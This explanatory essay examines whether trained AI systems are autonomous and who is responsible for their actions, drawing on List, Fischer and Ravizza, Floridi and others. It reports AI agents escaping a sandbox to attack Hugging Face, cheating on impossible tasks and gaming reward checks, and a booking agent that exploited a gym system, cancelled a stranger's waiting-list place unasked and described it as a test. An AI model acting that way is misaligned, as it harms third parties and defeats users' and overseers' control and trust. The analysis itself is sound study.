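# Autonomy, opacity and responsibility in trained AI systems

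## How training shapes behaviour, and what autonomy and responsibility mean

Today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their behaviour from training, a process in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well on examples and tasks. No one writes this behaviour out by hand or can fully work it out from the numbers afterwards. This raises the ethical questions of whether such a system is autonomous in a sense that would allow it to be held responsible for what it does, and whether its developers remain responsible for particular actions they could not have predicted.

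Both questions have become more practical since companies began turning language models into AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. Agents are easy to set up. Tuquero (2026) explains in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that a person gives a large language model access to tools such as web search and adds a set of instructions. The agent can then run without anyone watching.

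### What developers write and what training produces

A programmer writing a gym's booking software might include a line that puts a customer on the waiting list once twenty people have booked a class. If a customer is put on the list by mistake, someone can search the program, find the faulty line and learn who wrote it. Large programs contain many bugs, but a person wrote every rule in them.

A neural network is a very long series of arithmetic steps. The computer turns the input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them through simple functions and repeats this layer after layer. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Programmers write the code for the layers and the training procedure, but they don't write lines of code that specify the network's behaviour. The same code could be used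 for a network that ends up courteous and one that ends up rude.

In a language model, the arithmetic ends in a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of option i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over all the options, so that the probabilities add up to 1. T is the "temperature", a setting chosen by the people who run the system. Suppose there are two options, with scores 2 and 0, and T is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so the first option has a probability of 7.39/8.39, or about 88%, and the second about 12%. The computer picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. With the same prompt and the same weights, roughly one run in eight will pick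 the second option. At a temperature of 0.5 the first option's probability rises to 98%, and at 2 it falls to 73%.

A single draw may not matter much, but a reply can contain hundreds, and each changes the text on which the next depends. If the most likely option had an 88% chance at each of ten draws, it would be chosen every time in only about 28% of cases. The differences can grow further with an agent, because an early draw may determine which web page it opens, and the contents of that page then become part of the input.

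Developers can remove most of this randomness by always picking the top-scoring option. The deeper source of unpredictability is that they still would not know which option scores highest on a prompt nobody has tried. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are set by training.

Training on examples works by correcting the network's guesses. The computer gives the network a piece of text with the next token hidden and measures the error as −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If the real text continued with the 12% option in the earlier two-option example, the error is about 2.1. Calculus shows how to reduce it by raising the score of the right option and lowering the score of the wrong one, both in proportion to 0.88, the probability given to the wrong option. A step of half that size would move the scores from 2 and 0 to about 1.56 and 0.44,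 and the right option's probability would rise from 12% to about 25%. In a real network, the procedure can't change the scores directly, so it works backwards through the layers and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It does this over an enormous quantity of text.

Developers then usually train the model by reward. The model attempts a task, a scorer (a person, another model or an automatic check) grades the attempt, and the procedure makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grade covers only what the scorer checks. If an automatic check looks only at whether a program's final answers are right, an attempt that found the answers in a stray file gets the same grade as an honest one. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero that some agents are trained to be highly persistent and are sometimes given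 impossible tasks, and that in some of those cases they looked for ways to cheat. Maarten Sap, also at Carnegie Mellon, gave a simpler explanation, that training teaches models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other things people expect, such as not breaking into computer systems.

So developers choose a great deal. They choose:

- the data, meaning which text and which examples of good answers go in;
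- the objective, meaning what counts as an error and what earns a reward;
- the tests that the system must pass before anyone uses it;
- the release, meaning who gets the system, when, and with which tools and safeguards.

Developers do not write the rules that come out of training, if "rules" is the right word for what billions of weights do together. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a similar division of labour across dozens of AI breaches, in which humans defined the objective and the agents improvised the means. In the best-known of these breaches, in July 2026, OpenAI was running agents in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Tuquero, the agents got online anyway and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, after concluding that it would have the solution to their test. OpenAI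 called the behaviour "unexpected", but it had chosen to reduce the models' cybersecurity guardrails for the test.

Some programs were unpredictable to their developers even before machine learning. The philosopher Misselhorn (2022) points out in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* that the developers of even a fairly simple chess program could not directly determine its move in a given position, and that the program plays far better than they do. But developers who write a chess program by hand can explain a bad move using the rule they wrote for evaluating positions, whereas the developers of a trained network have no such rule to consult. This inability to tell why a system produced a given output is usually called opacity, or the "black box" problem.

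### Three senses of autonomy

The idea of self-government underlies both the engineer's use of "autonomous" for a car that drives itself and the philosopher's use of it for a person who lives by her own judgment. In *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, Wheeler observes that for machines, governing means controlling, as the Watt governor controlled the speed of steam engines. Wheeler then distinguishes a demanding kind of self-government, which requires an agent to have its own goals, from a milder kind. A machine such as a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon has the milder kind as soon as people hand it significant control over some domain.

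That milder kind is operational autonomy, the ability of a system to carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. Misselhorn's example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which cleans the house without constant supervision. A system can have operational autonomy without having personal or moral autonomy. The vacuum cleaner lacks personal autonomy, which is governing oneself by one's own aims and values, because the clean floor is its owner's aim. It also lacks moral autonomy, which is the capacity to recognise moral reasons and bind oneself to act on them. If its noise wakes a sick child, it cannot treat that as a reason to stop.

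Personal autonomy is harder to define. Wheeler builds on an analysis by Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, who treats autonomy as a matter of degree. An agent has more of it the more its own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arose from within it rather than from outside design, and the more it can reflect on them and change them. Machine learning clearly provides some of the first. Wheeler thinks Boden's account leaves out the most important element, a fully autonomous agent's ability to form its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience and evidence. A common explanation of what makes a plan one's own refers to a governing set of "pro-attitudes", roughly the higher-order desires, values and beliefs by which someone approves of some things and prefers them to others. Wheeler concedes that a full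 answer would need an account of the self, and perhaps of consciousness. Having values that came from outside cannot be enough to disqualify a machine, since children get many of their values from parents and schools.

People can also have personal autonomy without moral autonomy. A swindler may live entirely by aims that he has examined and endorsed, but his moral autonomy depends on whether he can recognise that his victims' losses count against what he is doing, and can act on that recognition.

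People usually have the moral sense of autonomy in mind when they ask whether a machine could be a moral agent, a being that can itself act rightly or wrongly and answer for what it does. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines* sets out and criticises the views of the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who reserve this kind of autonomy for human beings. They grant that machines can work independently of human control, which they call the engineering sense of autonomy, but hold that moral agency requires the capacity to choose freely how one acts. Johnson and a co-author compare a traffic light with a police officer directing traffic. Both perform the same function, but only the officer can be praised or blamed. The tasks people delegate to machines can still matter morally. Tollon's example is automatic emergency braking, where lives depend on the system detecting an object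 ahead and stopping the car.

Tollon objects to both senses. He argues that the engineering sense fails to describe how people actually develop these systems. This objection has some merit, since a vacuum cleaner runs alone only because people designed, tested and scheduled it. Operational autonomy is therefore always partial independence from human direction. His objection to the moral sense is more fundamental. If moral agency requires free choice, we can't decide whether machines have moral agency until we settle whether humans have free will, which may take a long time.

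### The conditions of responsibility

Before people hold each other responsible for an act, they require two conditions that go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The first is control, which means the act must have its source in the person. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control. The second is knowledge, which means the person must have been aware of what she was doing and of the circumstances that made it harmful. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial lacks that knowledge.

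A person who fails to meet one of these conditions may still be responsible for an outcome if an earlier choice of theirs led to it. Philosophers call this tracing. A nurse who never looked at the label was also ignorant, but her ignorance was her own doing. A drunk driver may have had no real control at the moment of the crash, but he had it when he ordered his fourth drink with his car keys in his pocket. Tracing works only if the person could reasonably have foreseen, when making the earlier choice, roughly what might follow.

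In setting out the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons, Misselhorn names three criteria for responsibility: intention, awareness of the consequences, and control. Intention fits less well than the other two as a general requirement, because people often hold each other responsible for harm caused by carelessness. If neither the humans nor the machine meets the criteria, there may be a responsibility gap, in which blame for a harm seems appropriate but no one can fairly be blamed.

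The most influential modern account of the control condition comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In one of their examples, a driver in an instruction car with dual controls steers to the right. Had she tried to go left, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car right anyway. She therefore lacked regulative control, the power to make the car go elsewhere. But she did steer the car in the normal way, without the instructor intervening. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, and they hold that moral responsibility requires no other kind of control.

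Guidance control has two parts. The process that leads to the act must be responsive to reasons, and it must be the agent's own.

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. To test for it, one keeps the same kind of process in place, changes the reasons, and asks what the agent would do. Fischer and Ravizza require more for recognising reasons than for acting on them. The agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and some of them must be moral. Someone who sees a ticket price of $1,000 as a reason to stay at home, but not a price of $2,000, has no such pattern. For acting, there need only be one possible situation in which the same process would lead the agent to do otherwise because there was sufficient reason to. Alfred Mele objected that this requirement is too weak. He described an agoraphobic man who would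 leave the house only if it were on fire. The man meets the requirement for acting, yet he does not seem to be in control of staying indoors on an ordinary day.

The second part, ownership, comes from what Fischer and Ravizza call taking responsibility. As they grow up, people come to see themselves, on good evidence, as the source of what they do and as fair targets for others' gratitude and resentment.

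The account is attractive for thinking about machines because it doesn't require solving the problem of free will first. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person could have guidance control even if the laws of nature fixed everything that happens, which makes Tollon's second complaint much weaker. Misselhorn likewise argues that determinism is no reason to deny that human beings are agents, and that indeterminism would not help, because it only adds chance. Similarly, a random draw between an 88% option and a 12% option makes a language model less predictable but no freer. Guidance control would require the probabilities to change because the reasons changed. It would also require ownership, and it is not obvious what a language model would have to do to meet that requirement.

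### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Suppose a bakery sells a cake containing traces of nuts because a mill mislabelled the flour. The baker had read the label and had no reason to doubt it. If a customer falls ill, is the baker responsible?

The baker is not blameworthy, because deserving blame for a wrong requires sufficient control and knowledge, and she lacked the knowledge through no fault of her own. She is still answerable. The customer can rightly ask her to explain what went into the cake and to justify how she checks her ingredients, and pointing to the flour would not be an adequate answer. She may also be liable, meaning obliged to bear the cost of the harm, whether or not she was at fault. Finally, she has a forward-looking duty to prevent the next case, perhaps by testing the flour or changing mills. She would have this duty even if the mill were wholly to blame for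 the first cake.

A person can also be blameworthy without owing compensation. A baker who knew that the flour was suspect and used it anyway is blameworthy even if, by luck, no customer had an allergy and there was no injury to compensate.

Arguments about AI often shift between these meanings, most easily when they concern liability. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, so liability stays close to blame. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm even if it took such precautions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes the choice between these rules as a core dispute over AI agents, and adds that responsibility can be divided among the maker of the model, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. A court can divide damages among these four parties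 by percentage, but it is less clear that blame can be divided in the same way.

### The fitness-class case

An incident in Australia with small consequences raises nearly all of these issues. A user asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking system and displaced another customer. ABC News, the news service of Australia's public broadcaster, reported the incident on 10 August 2026, and the other published accounts draw on that report.

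The user worked for a company that sells AI products to businesses and had been testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, with Anthropic's model Claude behind it. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), he asked the agent to make the booking because he found it a chore. The agent soon told him that it could book classes weeks earlier than the gym's rules allowed. He already knew this when he asked whether it could move him from fourth to first on the waiting list for a class later that week. The agent allegedly removed the person in first place, which moved the user up to third, and told him the removal was a test. When he asked it to reverse the cancellation, it replied that it could not.

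Accounts differ on what the other person lost. Axios wrote that the agent allegedly bumped them "from the class". The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, and TechSpot both say that the person lost a place on a waiting list. ASD also says that the user had not explicitly approved the removal. It treats the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

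"Not explicitly approved" leaves open whether the user approved implicitly. He could move from fourth place to first on the waiting list only if the three people ahead got in, dropped out or lost their places. He may have expected the agent to send the gym a polite message, or he may not have had any particular method in mind. But according to TechSpot, the agent had by then told him that it could get past the normal booking window, so he had some warning of the means it might use. The agent's developers had chosen the model's training and safeguards but knew nothing of this gym or this request. Someone else had built the booking system, which allegedly let one customer's software cancel another customer's place.

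Gupta (2026) wrote up the case for a small-business magazine on 12 August, in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*. By then, the displaced customer had not spoken publicly, and no one had reported a formal complaint.

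## The case that an AI system can be an autonomous agent

One would naturally say that the agent in the fitness-class incident wanted to get its user a place, found a weakness in the booking system and decided to use it. Some philosophers think such descriptions can be literally true of an AI system. Christian List (2025) gives a detailed version of this view in *Can AI systems have free will?* He approaches it through free will because people commonly treat it as a precondition for moral responsibility.

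### List's three conditions

List's test for free will is a checklist:

- intentional agency, meaning that the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- alternative possibilities, meaning that it could take more than one course of action;
- causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

He takes the three conditions to be jointly necessary and sufficient, perhaps with some refinement. They match distinctions that courts already draw. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three, while a sleepwalker who knocks someone down the stairs does not. No judge asks whether the defendant could break the laws of nature or chose the upbringing that formed her character. A definition that required either would imply that humans lack free will too.

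In List's first condition, a belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of how they are to be, or a ranking of possible outcomes. Neither has to feel like anything. List treats consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for free will.

In the second condition, List asks for more than Fischer and Ravizza do. Their driver can be responsible for turning right even though the instructor would have made the car go right anyway. Philosophers who share their view often cite Martin Luther, who allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other." Most people still think he acted freely. List replies that Luther could have recanted but chose not to, because recanting would have meant abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

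List tests whether a system meets the conditions by adapting an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People take the "intentional stance" towards something when they explain and predict its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and goals and assuming that it will act sensibly on them. For example, anyone can predict that a colleague who has seen a forecast of rain and hates getting wet will bring an umbrella, though nobody could predict this from the state of her neurons. Dennett held that a system is by definition intentional if this method predicts its behaviour usefully and on a large scale.

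Many people find it too generous to say that agency consists in the success of the intentional stance, since this seems to make agency depend on the observer. List therefore treats that success only as evidence of agency, much as physicists believe gravity is real because it explains how bodies move. He asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to see an AI system as an agent that chooses between options and controls what it does. An earlier version of the paper (List 2024) required this view of the system to be "explanatorily indispensable". The later wording is easier to satisfy, although he still wants the agential explanation to be clearly better than its rivals.

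### How a deterministic program could have alternatives

List argues that whether something is possible depends on the level at which one describes the system. This is a reply to the objection that a program seems to have no alternatives if it always does the same thing from the same starting point.

Suppose a very simple program has four exact internal states, numbered 1 to 4, and a rule f that fixes what comes next, with f(1) = 3 and f(2) = 4. Nothing is open at this level. Now describe the same program more coarsely. States 1 and 2 both count as A, "has the goal of moving the user up the list and knows a way to do it". State 3 is B, "cancels another customer's place", and state 4 is C, "asks the user first". If m(s) is the coarse description of state s, the states that can follow A are

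{m(f(s)) : m(s) = A} = {B, C}

Only one thing can happen given the program's exact state, but two can happen given the coarser description of its goal and knowledge. In a real network, each coarse state corresponds to a vast number of exact ones, which differ in details such as the wording of the prompt or the order of items on a web page. List holds that the coarse level is the right one for free will, because agents make choices and agents appear only at that level. Economists also use this level when they say that a shopper could have bought the other brand, since they don't first check whether physics allowed it.

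A sceptic will reply that A leaves the future open only because the description omits the details that settle it. List answers that our best explanations of agents need the coarser description, so we have no reason to treat it as second-rate. But the same reasoning gives a tossed coin two possible outcomes, since "tossed in the ordinary way" covers many exact throws, and the coin has no free will. Two possible outcomes become two options only when something with goals selects between them. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the first condition.

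The third condition, causal control, has a more exact test. A mental state is the "difference-making cause" of an action if the agent would not have done it without that state, and would still have done it with that state in other, similar circumstances. List's intention to vote yes in a committee explains why his arm goes up. The precise pattern of firing in his brain explains it less well, because a slightly different pattern would have raised the arm too. An AI system would have causal control if its goals and representations explained its actions better than the details of its arithmetic did.

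### Why unpredictability is not autonomy

If developers can't predict what a trained system will do, that could be a reason to think it makes its own choices. *Free will as structured unpredictability* similarly defines free will as a meaningful, non-random capacity for choice "beyond deterministic prediction". List rejects this link between free will and unpredictability. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so he orders something else every time he goes to a restaurant. The choice is still his, even though his friends can predict the order because they know his reasons.

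A system can be unpredictable without being autonomous. A roulette wheel is hard to predict, but it chooses nothing, and raising a language model's temperature makes it harder to predict without making it any freer. On List's test, unpredictability can even count against agency, because attributing goals to a system explains little if those goals don't help predict what it will do. OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face "unexpected", which is evidence about what OpenAI foresaw but doesn't show whether the agents were autonomous in more than the operational sense.

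### Free will without responsibility

List's conclusion about free will does not establish moral responsibility, because on his account free will is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. Responsibility also requires moral agency, which includes a capacity for moral cognition. He thinks that great apes probably meet all three of his conditions for free will, but that animals largely lack moral agency. His conditions also omit two of Fischer and Ravizza's requirements: that some of the reasons an agent recognises be moral ones, and that the process leading to the act be the agent's own. A system could therefore meet List's conditions with goals that a developer had given it, and opponents criticise the view partly for this reason.

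List does not say whether any existing system has free will. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, takes up that question in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), applying List's conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. His two examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an assassin drone that he discusses as a fictional case. He argues that the only workable way to explain how either behaves is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that both have "functional" free will, which he distinguishes from "physical" free will, the power of intentions to alter chains of physical causes. List objects that this distinction may make functional free will sound inferior. In List's view, free will exists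 only at the level of agents, so there is no physical version to compare it with.

Spitenik is a hypothetical drone with whatever abilities its story gives it, so it can help show what would follow if such a drone existed, but it can't show that any present system has free will. The claim about actual machines depends on Voyager and on how closely other agents resemble it. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela thinks the result applies broadly to current agents built on language models.

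The university's announcement adds that moral responsibility "may move" from the developer to the agent. Martela was more cautious in an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, where he compared the agent to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it out of biting, but its owner must still teach it to behave or keep it out of situations where it can do harm. Similarly, he said, the developer of a drone "still carries the main responsibility". The comparison is a good one, and it shows that he means blame in a weak sense. People scold a dog to change what it does next, and they can do so without assuming that it knew it was doing wrong, which blameworthiness would require.

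### Moral agents without minds

It is possible to call machines moral agents and leave free will out entirely. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, did so well before the first large language models. They begin with the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer has chosen to track. At a given level, something is an agent if it meets three criteria:

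- interactivity, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

"Autonomy" here is much closer to operational autonomy than to either of the demanding kinds. An ordinary thermostat still doesn't qualify, because it only reacts to the temperature and never revises its own rule. Whether a language model qualifies depends on the level at which we observe it. An engineer who tracks the weights after training sees no adaptation, because they stay fixed, but a user who tracks only the conversation sees a system that changes how it answers after being corrected.

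Floridi and Sanders then define morality as a threshold on the features under observation. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For a booking agent, the feature might be the number of other customers' places it cancels without their consent, with a threshold of zero. The agent in Australia would count as evil after a single such cancellation, regardless of what, if anything, was going on inside it.

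Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate moral agency from blame. In their "mind-less morality", a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. Animals and organisations can qualify on the same terms as programs. A program can therefore be accountable without being responsible. People can identify it as the source of a wrong and correct it, restrict it or shut it down, without supposing that it deserves to suffer for what it did.

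That is useful in practice, and it avoids waiting for a theory of mind. A moral agent is usually defined as a being that can act wrongly and answer for it, but Floridi and Sanders require only the first half. Their agent need not be able to explain or justify anything, so it need not be answerable, and it need not understand the threshold by which people judge it. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier criticises a later claim by Floridi that language models are agents without intelligence, and proposes keeping the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". That is close to List's second condition, and it makes it much harder to determine whether a model is an agent.

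### Autonomy that brings ethics with it

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University define autonomy so strictly that an autonomous machine could not behave unethically. They criticize AI researchers and lawmakers for using "autonomous" to mean independent of human control. A household robot that is independent in this sense might still put the cat in the microwave to make dinner. Hooker and Kim use the word in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, where autonomy means acting on reasons that meet certain standards.

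The argument that an AI system can be an autonomous agent starts from the difference between action and mere behaviour. A hiccup has causes but no reasons. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups also has causes, in the brain, but the person can give a reason for it too, such as having heard that it might work. On this view, an action is behaviour that can be explained by both causes and reasons. The reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent to explain the behaviour.

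Hooker and Kim then argue that coherence has ethical consequences. If certain reasons justify an act for one agent, they justify it for every agent to whom they apply. So an agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons would still make sense if everyone with the same reasons did the same thing. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies and telling them would be pointless. The people who told the Nazi police they didn't know Anne Frank's whereabouts pass the test. Their purpose was to avoid giving the family away, and that would have worked even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

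The test must be applied to the agent's real reason, stated as generally as the agent holds it. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance with an instruction to use its siren for non-emergency patients on one particular route between 9 and 10 in the morning. A rule this narrow would pass, because other drivers would hardly be affected if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason is to get patients there faster, and if every ambulance used its siren for that, drivers would stop giving way. Testing a neural network would require working out what would happen if every ambulance followed it, which is difficult because the network is opaque. Hooker and Kim say that the output of a robot's neural network is only a cause of what the robot does, and that to be autonomous, the robot would also have to produce reasons and check them.

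The agent's removal of the customer would fail Hooker and Kim's test. If everyone on a waiting list removed the people above them to move up, positions on the list would mean nothing and removing people would gain nothing. The removal also interfered with the customer's plan to take the class if a place came up, which breaks a second principle they derive, respect for the autonomy of other agents.

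If unethical behaviour is not an exercise of agency, as Hooker and Kim say, then the swindler in the previous section isn't acting when he cheats people, and it is hard to see why anyone may blame him. A machine could never be blameworthy either, because autonomy would guarantee good conduct and any machine that did wrong would not be acting. Hooker and Kim could reply that the swindler is to blame for failing to use a capacity he has, but a machine with the same capacity could also fail to use it, so autonomy would no longer guarantee good conduct. Their account is more convincing as a standard for designers than as a way of deciding who is responsible after something goes wrong.

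### The fitness class, condition by condition

List's conditions are more informative when applied to the Australian case. The agent told its user that the booking system did not check who was authorised to cancel other people's reservations (quoted in Willison 2026). An intentional explanation fits the agent's removal of the first person on the waiting list, because that step made sense given a representation of how the booking system worked and a goal. Nobody has offered an explanation in terms of the weights. The user also took the intentional stance when he wrote on his blog, "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful" (quoted in SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*).

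The agent, in this sense, is the whole system, not just Claude or the computer it ran on. Claude produced text, and the OpenClaw software turned the text into commands. List would attribute any free will to that system, just as people attribute a decision to a person rather than to her brain.

The agent had alternative possibilities. It could have reported the flaw and stopped, or asked whether the user really wanted someone removed. Sharma (2026) notes in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* that the user had never requested this. The agent could have taken either course with the same goal and the same knowledge of the flaw. If the weights, the prompt and the random draws together fixed what happened, List would say that they did so at the wrong level to rule out these alternatives.

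Causal control is much less certain. Without the goal of moving its user up, the agent would plausibly have left the waiting list alone. But the second half of the test is whether it would also have removed someone in similar circumstances with the same goal, and no published account reports that anyone ran the request again. The goal would explain the removal well if the agent cancelled a stranger's place in nine runs out of ten. If it did so in only one, the goal would explain why it was looking at the waiting list but not why it removed anyone. The agent also called the removal a test. If that was accurate, the aim that made the difference was to check the flaw, and moving the user up was a by-product. However, the model generated that message too, and it may not be a reliable record of what led to the cancellation.

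Another objection is that the agent did nothing until its user asked. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued for this reason that people should see such machines as collaborators whose work humans initiate, supervise and manage. List instead compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is real but dormant for part of the year. Both descriptions partly fit this case. The user started the task and asked about the waiting list, but he wasn't supervising when the agent cancelled the other customer's place.

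### Thermostats and chess programs

If being explainable in terms of beliefs, desires and choices were enough for free will, a thermostat would have free will. It "believes" that the room is too cold, "wants" it warmer and "chooses" to switch on the heating. This kind of explanation fits a chess program even better, because the program compares the legal moves and picks the one that its scoring rule ranks highest.

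List replies that we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. The thermostat doesn't meet this condition. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, and this fully explains what the thermostat does. List says the same of the chess program, which we can describe as a fixed function from each board position to the next. We have no such alternative explanation for human behaviour, and he suggests that an AI system could be complex enough for the same to be true of it.

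This rules out the thermostat, but the chess program is harder to exclude. Nobody could write out its function position by position, since chess has more than 10^40 positions. The short description is that the program picks the move with the highest score, and List concedes that someone might see this as the language of choice again. Since he allows that free will may come in degrees, he could consistently grant the chess program a minimal degree of it, but we could then infer even less about responsibility from free will.

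A full mechanical explanation of a large language model is out of reach in practice. That isn't enough to make the model an agent, because nobody can explain a thunderstorm molecule by molecule either, and a thunderstorm isn't an agent. The intentional explanation must itself succeed. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* offers some support for the view that it does. People often attribute beliefs to someone because of a stable pattern of behaviour, such as never eating meat and campaigning against farming animals, and a language model might show patterns of that kind. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues for examining a system's architecture as well, since behaviour alone can mislead. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Jen Semler (2025) accepts that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent, even without consciousness, but argues that the language models and other learning systems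 of the time had no mental states, even on views as permissive as Dennett's.

It is also odd that a system can pass this test partly because people don't understand it. If engineers found a short mechanical explanation of why the booking agent cancelled that customer's place, the case for its free will would become weaker, although the agent hadn't changed. On Dennett's version, explanatory success defines agency, so it is hard to avoid saying that the system had stopped being an agent. List can say that the engineers had found better evidence about what the system had always been, but he would then have to admit that its opacity had made it look more like an agent than it was.

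## The case that AI systems lack moral autonomy

Even if List is right and the booking agent had goals, faced alternatives and controlled what it did, it could still lack moral autonomy. An agent can pursue a goal without recognising that a stranger's place on a waiting list is a reason against its plan. Most critics of machine moral agency think AI systems lack something it requires, such as feeling or states that mean something to the system itself. Others grant that engineers might one day supply everything required, but argue that values supplied by an engineer would still not be the machine's own.

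### Commitment and sampling

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot make the commitments that responsibility requires. The argument covers systems built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
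3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take actions as their own.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives a friend with someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver has committed himself to a course of action, and the friend can demand that he answer for it, while the person having the seizure has committed himself to nothing. Carelessness is harder to explain this way, because people blame a driver who forgets to check her mirror even though she hasn't committed herself to anything either. Perhaps her forgetting expresses how little she cares about cyclists, but calling that a commitment stretches the word.

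"Intentionality" in the second premise is the philosophical term for being about something. When a person sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog and means something to her. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that reads 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, whereas a thermometer that reads 22°C in an 18°C room is malfunctioning rather than mistaken. Keshet holds that commitments need intrinsic intentionality because a person who intends to keep a promise understands that she has bound herself and can recognise when she has failed.

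The third premise defines free will as acting for reasons and owning one's actions, which does not require an open future, so Keshet and List have no dispute about determinism. They disagree about what it takes to have beliefs and goals, which makes the fourth premise the important one.

Keshet gives several reasons to think that AI systems lack moral autonomy. Training on text rewards a model for matching the statistical regularities of language, whether or not the sentences are true. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad added the "symbol grounding problem". If a system's symbols are defined only by other symbols, it is unclear how any of them could come to mean something to the system. Some models now also process images and sound, but Keshet cites studies in which they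 relied on the text and made too little use of the picture.

Keshet also denies that sampling, the random draw that picks each token, amounts to choosing, because randomness makes the output indeterminate without making the model its author. The same goes for "reasoning" models that write out several solutions and keep the most frequent answer, since counting answers is different from being convinced by one.

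This is correct about sampling but settles little, because List doesn't base choice on randomness either. The important question is whether the computation that produces the scores includes anything like weighing reasons. Keshet calls that computation a mapping from inputs to outputs, but one could describe a brain the same way. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. It says that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of next-token prediction, but training by reward uses attempts the model has sampled. Reward doesn't supply commitments, but it does shape the system alongside the regularities of human text.

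### What a functionalist rejects

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a commitment because of its causal role, meaning what brings it about, how it interacts with other states and what it leads the system to do. A functionalist can accept Keshet's first three premises, as long as "intrinsic" doesn't refer to something beyond causal role. But they can reject the fourth, because on their view a network has commitments if it contains states that play the role of commitments.

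Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But most functionalists also care about inner organisation. Two programs might give identical answers to sums, one by looking them up in a table and the other by adding, and a functionalist can say that only the second does arithmetic. Keshet's reply works against someone who thinks only outward behaviour matters, but it mostly repeats the fourth premise when used against other functionalists.

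Whether the premise is true depends on which theory of mental content is right. The thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* compares several. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a wolf tracking an injured caribou represents it by combining sights, sounds and smells into an internal state that stands for the prey and guides the chase. A machine could have such states. Theories that derive meaning from a creature's evolutionary history are less favorable to machine representation, because machines have no such history. The thesis favors the theories that allow machine representation, but still denies that existing systems respond to moral reasons consistently enough to be moral agents.

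Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a deterministic world, might object that a model's behaviour only needs the right kind of cause. Keshet accepts their view of free will but says that models fail even this standard, because statistical correlations rather than reasons govern what they do. But being governed by correlations doesn't rule out responding to reasons. Electrical signals govern what happens in a person's brain, and she may still respond to reasons. Applying Fischer and Ravizza's test depends more on experiments in which the reasons change than on a description of the system's architecture.

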